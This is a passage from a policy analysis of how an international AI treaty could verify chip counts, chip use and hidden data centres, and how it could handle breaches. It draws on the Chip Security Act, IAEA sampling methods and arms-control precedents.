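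Voltgrid News adds that the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory tracking, says working prototypes exist for that chip. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, two people familiar with its operations told Reuters.

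None of these systems reports to an international body. Nvidia's customers hold the data and can show it to American export officials during an audit. China would probably not trust results from an American company's software, so a treaty agency would need its own servers in places both sides could inspect.

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that could reveal illegal diversion.

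Commerce could accept inspections of the buyer's site or statements from companies instead of a location signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners could prepare for them. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound, because smugglers have already relabelled servers before a visit they knew was coming.

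The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former chip designer, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the draft did not specify what would happen if users faked the signals or broke into the protected part of the chip.

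By 8 December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill, published on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week.

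The committee's version covers only chips in foreign countries. An estimated 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so this version would leave out most of what a treaty has to cover. But it would push chipmakers to do engineering that an agency could later use, because the same technology for proving a chip's location would also work in the United States.

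### Counting a random sample

The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of items that inspectors need to test. The same reasoning gives the chance that a sample of a chosen size will expose a gap. If a share m of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random, that chance is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

Each chip they pick has a probability of 1 − m of being present, so multiplying that figure by itself n times gives the chance that they find every chip in place. If 1 percent are missing and inspectors check 300:

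1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent

The size of the site hardly affects this result, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. But 1 percent of a large site is a lot of chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, the chances are:

| Chips missing | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 2,500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 120 (enough for MIRI's banned level in 100 days) | 30% | 70% | 95% |
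| 16 (MIRI's monitoring limit) | 5% | 15% | 33% |

Frequent small checks can make up for the low odds of detection in a single visit. Suppose inspectors visit about once a week and check a new random sample of 300 chips each time. If 120 chips are missing, the inspectors have an even chance of noticing within two visits and a 99 percent chance within 14, or roughly 100 days. An annual inspection of the same total number of chips would be just as likely to reveal that some were missing, but possibly long after the owner had finished the training run.

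These figures assume that inspectors choose the chips themselves after the operator has committed to a list, and that they can recognise a fake. Inspectors would connect to each server and have its chips sign a challenge. They would have to disconnect the server from the network first, so that a chip in another building couldn't sign in place of a missing one. Timing the reply would not be enough to rule this out, because a signal can travel to a chip 100 km away and back in under a millisecond.

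A gap is also not proof of cheating, because chips break and operators send them away for repair. If 1 percent of a site's chips were at a repair shop, nearly every sample of 300 would include at least one of them. Operators would have to record repairs promptly, and inspectors would need to check some of those records by visiting the repair shop.

### Accounting for chip-hours

A chip can stay in its declared rack and still be used for forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a log of chip activity that inspectors can verify. The operator would then have to show that the time left unexplained was too short for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this argument "non-trivial" and point to work by Baker and colleagues on how to make it.

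The difficulty depends heavily on the treaty's limit. On the assumptions used earlier (8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed), one H100 does about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour ≈ 280,000 chip-hours

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours available in a year. The operator would have to account for 99.97 percent of them to rule out a run at MIRI's banned level, but only 68 percent to rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

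No method could do this alone. The table lists the main options and how close each is to use, drawing on Ansari's ratings and Scher and Thiergart's estimates. The last row covers ordinary nuclear inspection tools applied to chips.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Who rented how many chips and for how long | In use |
| Power metering | Roughly how hard a site is working | In use |
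| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Works if owners cooperate |
| Network limits | Whether groups of chips can train together | Proposed, with mostly existing equipment |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job is genuine | Proposed |
| Secure monitor beside the chip | What the chip is calculating | Proposed |
| Meter inside the chip | How much calculation the chip has done | Proposed, though chips have insecure counters |
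| Verified power-off | Whether the chips are idle | Proposed, with existing seals, meters and cameras |

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses for billing. These records would be a good start for a log, but they don't cover companies that run their own chips, and a customer can split its work between several providers.

### Re-running samples of declared training

Inspectors could test a log by repeating part of the work it records. During training, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy and of the code and data. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the model but would stop the developer from changing the files later without being detected. Inspectors would then pick a stretch of training at random, start from the saved copy at its beginning, repeat the calculations and compare the result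 with the next saved copy.

The repeat would have to run on computers that both sides trusted not to leak the model or fake the result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Repeated runs also rarely match exactly, because chips may round numbers differently when they do the same sums in a different order. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

Re-running logged jobs would be a good way to expose invented ones. If 1 percent of the entries in a log were false, 300 random re-runs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula as for missing chips. Re-running would be worse at catching an owner who exaggerated how long genuine jobs took, because faults and network delays affect the speed of a large training run.

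If the owner of 100,000 H100s added 1 percent to the length of every job, this would hide 8.8 million chip-hours over a year. That would be enough for 31 training runs at MIRI's banned level, if the owner could use the scattered hours, but only about 3 percent of a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Logs and re-runs could therefore support a high limit but would probably be too imprecise for one as low as MIRI's.

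### Measuring power and network traffic

AI training produces a recognisable pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that software trained on such measurements identified it with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the owners in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their work.

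Even if no one disguised their jobs, an error rate of a few percent would be a burden. A data centre that ran 10,000 honest jobs would have to explain 500 of them if inspectors wrongly flagged 5 percent. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to some of a site's code so they could learn what its ordinary jobs look like.

Power figures alone are less informative. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, an average of 150 kW. A similar run would add only 0.15 percent to the load of a data centre that draws 100 MW. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, as AI training.

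Restricting the network looks more promising because it makes large training runs impractical, so inspectors have less to detect. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large volumes of data, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

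Groups of 128 chips are too large for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, though, because 128 H100s could reach it on their own in about three months. Groups of 16 would need two years, but the largest models may not run well on so few chips. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a group of 128 would need about 250 years to reach it.

Network limits would also be less effective against training methods that exchange less data, which researchers are developing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that a treaty might ban research on decentralised training for this reason. Another difficulty is that developers now often improve a finished model by having it produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. Much of that work looks like ordinary use, and 128 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training in about nine days.

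### Monitors built into the hardware

A chip that securely measured its own work would avoid many of these problems. The H100 has counters for its operations, memory use and network traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. Ansari considers these counters adequate for cooperative owners but the weakest option against a determined cheat.

Two proposed designs would be harder to fool. The first would build about 10,000 small security blocks into each chip. These blocks would stop the chip from working once it had used up its licensed amount of computation, and they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. The second would place a secure processor beside the chip, in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job,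 or control which other chips the chip could communicate with.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of this second processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still rated this kind of metering as needing research and development, so a treaty signed soon would have to begin without it.

### Switching chips off

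The ISIA's rule that owners must switch off any chips it can't verify is harsh on owners, but inspectors could easily check that it was followed. They could test a sample of the chips to make sure they were genuine, watch staff disconnect the power, seal the cabinets, and leave cameras and an electricity meter behind. A set of 120 H100s can draw about 84 kilowatts, at up to 700 watts each, which would be obvious on the meter of a hall that was supposed to be idle.

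Keeping chips powered off reveals nothing about code or customers, so it would suit a site whose owner refused every other check. It also works for any training limit, however low. But a government could expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on. With 12,000 H100s, it could reach MIRI's banned level within a day, so the seals would give other states a warning but very little time to respond.

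### Watching what finished models do

Verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, such as designing its successor. In 2025, when MIRI published its drafts, it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up such work much. Scher now expects that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

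Scher suggests, among other things, monitoring what models produce and restricting chips so that they run only approved models. Many AI companies already screen their users' requests for signs of weapons work, but a treaty agency would need to know that every copy of a model was being monitored. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre that is secure enough to stop anyone copying them out. That could work for new models, but not for those whose weights are already public.

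Some algorithmic research also uses too few chips to meet the register's threshold. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the improvements were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A group of chips that small would fall below even MIRI's limit for monitoring. Checks on chip use can therefore constrain large training runs far better than they can constrain research into training models with less computing power.

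### Resident inspectors

Until remote monitoring is secure, chips that stay switched on would need people on site to monitor them. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations and cites a domestic precedent from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector can notice changes between formal inspections, such as new cables or a night delivery, and ask the staff about them immediately.

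AI companies have recently accepted something similar voluntarily. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

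These evaluators study models and safety practices rather than counting chips, and the companies chose whom to admit. A company that trusts METR might refuse an inspector who worked for a rival government. But treaty negotiators could reuse some tested language from the agreements on what residents may see and publish and who may edit their findings.

### Trade secrets and military sites

Checking how owners use their chips exposes more about them than counting the chips does. Network checks reveal how a company arranges its machines. Logs and re-runs come much closer to exposing its code, data and models, which competitors and foreign intelligence services want most.

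Giving inspectors an answer without the evidence behind it could limit the exposure. Some recent chips can create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from both. Scher proposes having an AI system review a developer's code in a similar setup and report only whether the code broke the rules. Inspectors would have to be sure that the developer had submitted the right code and hadn't tricked the AI reviewer. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the protected areas in existing chips may not be secure against a government.

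Negotiators would also have to decide who sees the results. The coalition draft would give China information about American companies' declared training runs, which the companies would probably find very hard to accept.

Neither of MIRI's drafts exempts military sites. An army or intelligence service may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for work that has nothing to do with AI, so the ISIA draft lets the agency use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites and stricter ones at data centres formerly used to train frontier models. The agency would work out the details with each owner, as long as it got the information it needed. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to sign, but smaller countries may object if the great powers' military sites are always inspected less strictly.

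Inspections of military data centres could follow the model of nuclear arms control. Under the START treaties, the host country could cover the warheads on a missile, and inspectors counted the shapes underneath without seeing the design. At a military data centre, the host could hide screens and labels while inspectors counted chips, examined the cables between groups of chips and sealed any machines that were switched off. Remote location checks would work poorly at these sites, because few armies would connect a classified computer to a server that foreigners controlled.

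An army might, however, insist on running secret work on a large cluster with fast connections. Inspectors could count its chips, but no existing method could assure a rival that the cluster wasn't training a forbidden model. The treaty could instead limit the size of such clusters. If the training limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, each side might tolerate a secret military cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would need more than three years to reach that limit. The same cluster could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so under MIRI's treaty the army would have to divide the chips into small groups, admit inspectors to its secret work or switch the cluster off.

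## Finding chips and data centres that nobody declared

Location checks, random counts and power meters all depend on chips being registered. Inspectors would need other ways to find unregistered chips, including the roughly one million untraced H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. No agency could search a large country building by building, so it would need leads.

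The table lists where leads could come from. The middle column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten and on Wasil and colleagues, who both sort detection methods by the cooperation each method needs. The last column suggests how the agency could check a tip from someone who stands to gain from an accusation.

| Source | Does it need the inspected state's consent? | How the agency could check a tip |
|---|---|---|
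| Satellite images | No | Order its own image from a company in another country |
| Images from aircraft | Yes, to enter the state's airspace | Compare them with satellite images from the same week |
| Electricity records | Usually, because a utility has to supply them | Compare customers' meters with the power entering their district |
| Customs and bank records | Not if another country holds them | Match them with the other party's records and the chip register |
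| Permits, news and other open sources | No | Find the original document and a second source that doesn't rely on it |
| Whistleblowers | No, though a state can punish them | Ask for details only an insider would know, then look for them in images or on site |
| Other states' intelligence | No | Ask for the underlying evidence and repeat the observation |

The two papers disagree about whether using electricity data to find undeclared data centres requires consent. Wasil and colleagues say it doesn't, partly because spies could obtain data about the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten say it requires the utility's cooperation. The second view fits an international agency better, since its members would be unlikely to let it use spies.

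### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what sites of three sizes would look like from outside, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide them.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel, supermarket or office |
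| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

The difference lies mainly in the cooling. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but give off about 10 MW of heat. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a good reason to look closer. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a supermarket. A site with 100 uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

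Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures from better angles, which helps a little in finding a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents. But they also show only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let them fly.

The main test of these limits is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well under 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this analysis alone. They write that it shows sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do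 better.

The paper doesn't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. In a national search, wrongly flagging even 1 percent of ordinary buildings would give inspectors 10,000 false leads for every million examined.

Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size less likely to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out concealed sites even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

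### What Epoch AI's catalogue shows

Epoch AI's researchers have found many large data centres using public information. They begin with news, company announcements and social media posts, then look in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

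This catalogue now has 96 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten give an outdated figure of 15 percent. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

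Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites, whose owners usually announce them or file for permits that anyone can read, so neither percentage is a detection rate. The catalogue shows how much a small research group can locate when few owners are hiding, and it would be a poor guide to a search for a secret government site. Epoch AI also warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

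A 10 MW site can usually be identified by its cooling equipment, but Amazon's standard data centre is an exception. It has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Analysts can learn a lot from images of a site once they know where it is. Epoch AI estimates a building's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which was far too high for the building.

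The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also finds images more useful for testing claims than for finding sites from scratch. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when the permits covered 15.

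The same study calls automatic detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present". Clymer's program suggests the work is further along, though recognising data centres in a test sample is much easier than searching a country. Cost is another obstacle. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million at that price. The agency could use free, lower-resolution images to watch for construction and buy detailed ones only for suspicious sites.

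Scher and Thiergart note that ordinary images are also unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Thermal images could show whether a building is in use, since a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take such images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Inspectors would still need records, a witness or a visit to find out whether the machines inside contained AI chips.

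### What electricity records add

A utility can easily see a 10 MW load, but it is hard to identify as a data centre because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137) also draw a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100 kW load would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about small sites. He starts with 16 H100s, the monitoring limit in MIRI's draft treaty. With its share of the server's other parts, each chip uses about 1 kW, and cooling adds around 60 percent:

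16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

That is about as much as 20 American households use, so a site of this size would stand out on a home's meter. For commercial meters, Parshall looks at the size of the load and also its load factor, which is the customer's average demand divided by its peak demand. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while chips that train continuously would have one close to 1.

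Few other buildings draw power that steadily. Among those that average more than 50 kW, the load of about 30 H100s, only 6 of 796 in a sample of real meters had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model of the whole American building stock, about 8 of 492,000 did. Depending on which share is right, between 8 and 3,700 American buildings of this size would have meter readings like a data centre's, and even the higher number would be a manageable list.

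Koopmanschap and Barten therefore seem too pessimistic about detecting 100 kW loads in a country whose utilities share detailed records. But one meter can serve a whole campus, where a few chips would add little to the total. Inspectors would have to visit some of those sites, though in many of Parshall's scenarios they would need no more visits than the roughly 30,000 that America's workplace safety regulator makes each year.

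Utilities already run similar searches. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, traced the differences and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

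Parshall assumes that investigators can trust the data and that the site uses the public grid. The first assumption suits a government policing its own companies, but it is much weaker when the government is the suspect, because it may own the utility or be able to order it to change the records. The agency could put its own meters at substations and check them against the customers' readings, as the Canadian utility did, so that a false reading would leave a gap. But few governments would welcome those meters, because they would also reveal how active factories and military bases were.

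### Paper trails and people

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' documents could help to reveal a hidden site. They also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing buildings with their plans, to find any undeclared rooms in declared data centres.

Some of these records are outside the suspected state's control. If a country imports far more AI hardware than its declared data centres need, the exporting countries' customs data should show it. Banks can report unusual purchases, as they already do for suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one such report led American investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. But banks report to their own governments, which would decide what to pass on to the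 agency.

Smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they leave fewer traces. But a serious attempt to develop frontier AI would still need scarce experts. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This advantage for inspectors would shrink if AI systems took over most of the research.

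A whistleblower can reveal a building's purpose and the names of the people who run it, which images can't show. Scher suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement.

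Such a scheme would need changes before it could expose a secret state project. There might be no fine to pay the reward from, so the agency would need its own fund. Informants would risk much more than their careers, and Scher proposes guaranteeing asylum for them and their families. Large rewards also encourage people to make up stories, which is a reason to pay only after inspectors have confirmed the report.

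Some witnesses will never come forward unless someone asks them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff, and Scher would extend that right to interviews with AI researchers and officials who might know of a secret project. An official from the interviewee's country might sit in to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but this could discourage honest answers.

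### Testing a rival's accusation

Scher notes that American and Russian arms control treaties, from SALT I in 1972 to New START, expressly allowed each side to use its own intelligence tools, known as national technical means, and banned interference with them. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule. But the agency would have to decide how far to believe what governments told it, because the states with the best satellites and spies also have the strongest motives to accuse each other.

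In 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. It could do this because it had the documents. A chip agency should likewise ask for coordinates, dates and original images when a government reports an undeclared data centre, since it can't test a summary.

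The agency can also check whether its own instruments support the claim. The United States has alleged that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The test-ban treaty's international sensor network detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no sign of one either, but called the public evidence inconclusive because American intelligence has many other sources of data. An agency in this position could report that it had been unable to confirm the accusation, but it couldn't clear the accused country.

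The agency would be wise to sign contracts with satellite companies in several countries before the first dispute. The US government can stop American companies from releasing images of particular places, a power called shutter control, according to Asia Times. An agency that bought only from those companies would have trouble checking an American claim, or a claim about an American site.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than collecting more of the same kind. Suppose governments report 100 buildings, and 10 of them contain hidden chips. A check that catches 80 percent of real sites and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 8 real sites and 9 false ones. A second check, equally accurate but based on a different kind of evidence, would narrow those 17 to about 6 real sites and 1 false one.

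Combining two checks works only if they fail for different reasons, as a satellite image and an electricity record usually would. Two governments that rely on the same informant count as one source. The agency could also record how often each government's tips prove correct, and give the accused state a chance to explain before asking for a short-notice inspection.

### Why a falling threshold makes the search harder

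Breaking a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within 100 days would take roughly 120,000 H100s, which satellites should find if nobody has hidden them. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would take 1,200, which would fit in an ordinary-looking building. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take 120, and satellites would be of little use in finding them, even on the first day.

A treaty with a high limit would gradually run into the same problem, because the limit has to come down as training methods improve. In August 2026, Barnett cited estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

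The lower figure has more support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, based on a study from 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3-fold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each of several scores on a capability index. The result depends on how much weight its author chose to give each score.

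If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the time until a tenth as many chips can do the same work is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

The table applies this to a training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today, assuming it takes the same number of days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
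| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

At 3-fold a year, a run that today needs a site satellites can find would fit in an ordinary-looking building in about two years and in a container in about four. The 1.5-fold row is the researcher Robi Rahman's assumption for a world that restricts AI research as MIRI proposes, and Parshall adopts it. The restrictions would therefore give the inspectors several more years, if states could enforce them.

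Progress may slow under a treaty anyway. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The benefits of both changes depend on the size of the training run. If that is right, small secret runs may have gained less than the usual estimates imply, and a cap on large runs would itself hold back further gains. The evidence is partly extrapolated, so relying on it to set a limit would be risky.

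More efficient hardware also makes the search harder. Parshall's figures suggest that some of Nvidia's newer servers need about half as much power as H100 servers for the same computing capacity. A 10 MW site could then hold around 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, and smaller sites would see a similar gain.

Faster progress also gives inspectors less time. Parshall uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting, on the reasoning that a developer who waits can overtake a slower run by using better chips, better methods and more money:

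T = 1 ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of computing power per dollar, training efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Under MIRI's restrictions, it would be about two years, because all three rates would be lower. A training run at a secret site might therefore have to last much longer, which would give the agency more time to find the site.

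A falling limit would also require the search to continue for as long as old chips worked and training methods improved, even if no new chips escaped the register. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a hidden group of 1,000 chips that was too small to matter in the first year could do the work of 9,000 two years later. Barnett thinks the whole approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card ever became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

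## What the agency could do about a breach

Suppose the agency suspects, from electricity records and a satellite image, that a warehouse holds 1,200 undeclared H100s. It could ask the government for an explanation, send inspectors if the treaty allowed it, and tell the members what the inspectors found. It would have no police or army, so if the government refused to switch the chips off, other states would have to decide what to do.

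### From a suspicion to a finding

Most anomalies would probably turn out to be late paperwork, faulty meters or ordinary businesses, so the process starts with questions. Under both of MIRI's drafts, any member can raise a concern about another member, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. If the government that asked isn't satisfied, it can request a challenge inspection.

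| | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention | ISIA draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | No single deadline | 10 days | 5 days |
| Inspecting a suspected site | The Board can demand access | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object | Needs 8 of 15 council votes |
| Who decides there was a breach | The Board, by simple majority | Member states, by two-thirds if they can't agree | The council, by simple majority |
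| What the organisation can impose | Loss of technical help and membership rights | Loss of membership rights | More monitoring, limits on AI work, an order to give up chips |
| What it needs states for | Sanctions and force | Sanctions and force | Sanctions, force, and taking chips from a state that refuses to give them up |

Inspectors can establish that a warehouse contains 1,200 chips that are not on the register. Governments decide whether to call that a breach, and they don't always treat similar cases alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, the formal term for breaking a safeguards agreement.

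*Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, an analysis of the IAEA's procedure, says it is essential to be clear about what "non-compliance" covers. Daley proposes that the parties to an AI agreement agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences should be. Defining a breach should be easier for chips than for uranium experiments, because the treaty already sets a numerical threshold. If an annex defined any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents as a breach once a grace period had passed, the council would only have to vote on the response.

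### A challenge inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right of any global arms control treaty. A member that suspects another of a breach can request an inspection by sending its evidence to the Director-General and the Executive Council. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the Director-General must pass the request on to the suspected country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, and its discussions must not delay the team.

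The inspected state can still keep inspectors out for up to five days, counting the 12 hours' notice. It can negotiate over the exact boundary of the site, and it need not let anyone inside until 108 hours after the team lands. The inspectors then have 84 hours on site, and the state can cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has repeatedly accused Russia of violations. A government that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence, risks looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. Members can raise their doubts privately first. A state that is still worried after 60 days can ask for a special session of all the members, which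 is less risky than sending inspectors.

If an AI treaty copied the convention's voting rule, governments might never request its inspections either. The ISIA draft partly avoids this problem by letting the council start an inspection based on its own staff's analysis, without an accusation from any government. Negotiators could go further and give each major power a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that require no accusation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases, and the two countries used them routinely for a decade. An AI version would have to include undeclared buildings, which would be much harder to negotiate.

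The 24 hours' notice in MIRI's drafts is long enough to empty a small site. A group of 120 H100s fits in 15 servers that together weigh about two tonnes, so one lorry could take them. The right to watch the exits and search departing vehicles during those hours therefore matters as much as the inspection itself, but the agency could use it only if it already had people in the country.

### Referral to the Security Council

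The IAEA's statute requires it to notify the UN Security Council of questions within the Council's responsibilities. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director-General, who informs the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The IAEA has few penalties of its own. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat write in *IAEA safeguards sanctions* that any list of formal measures "practically stops with the statutory provisions". The agency can withdraw technical help and suspend a state's membership rights, but neither would hurt a government determined to build a bomb. The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

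The Council has handled three large nuclear cases very differently.

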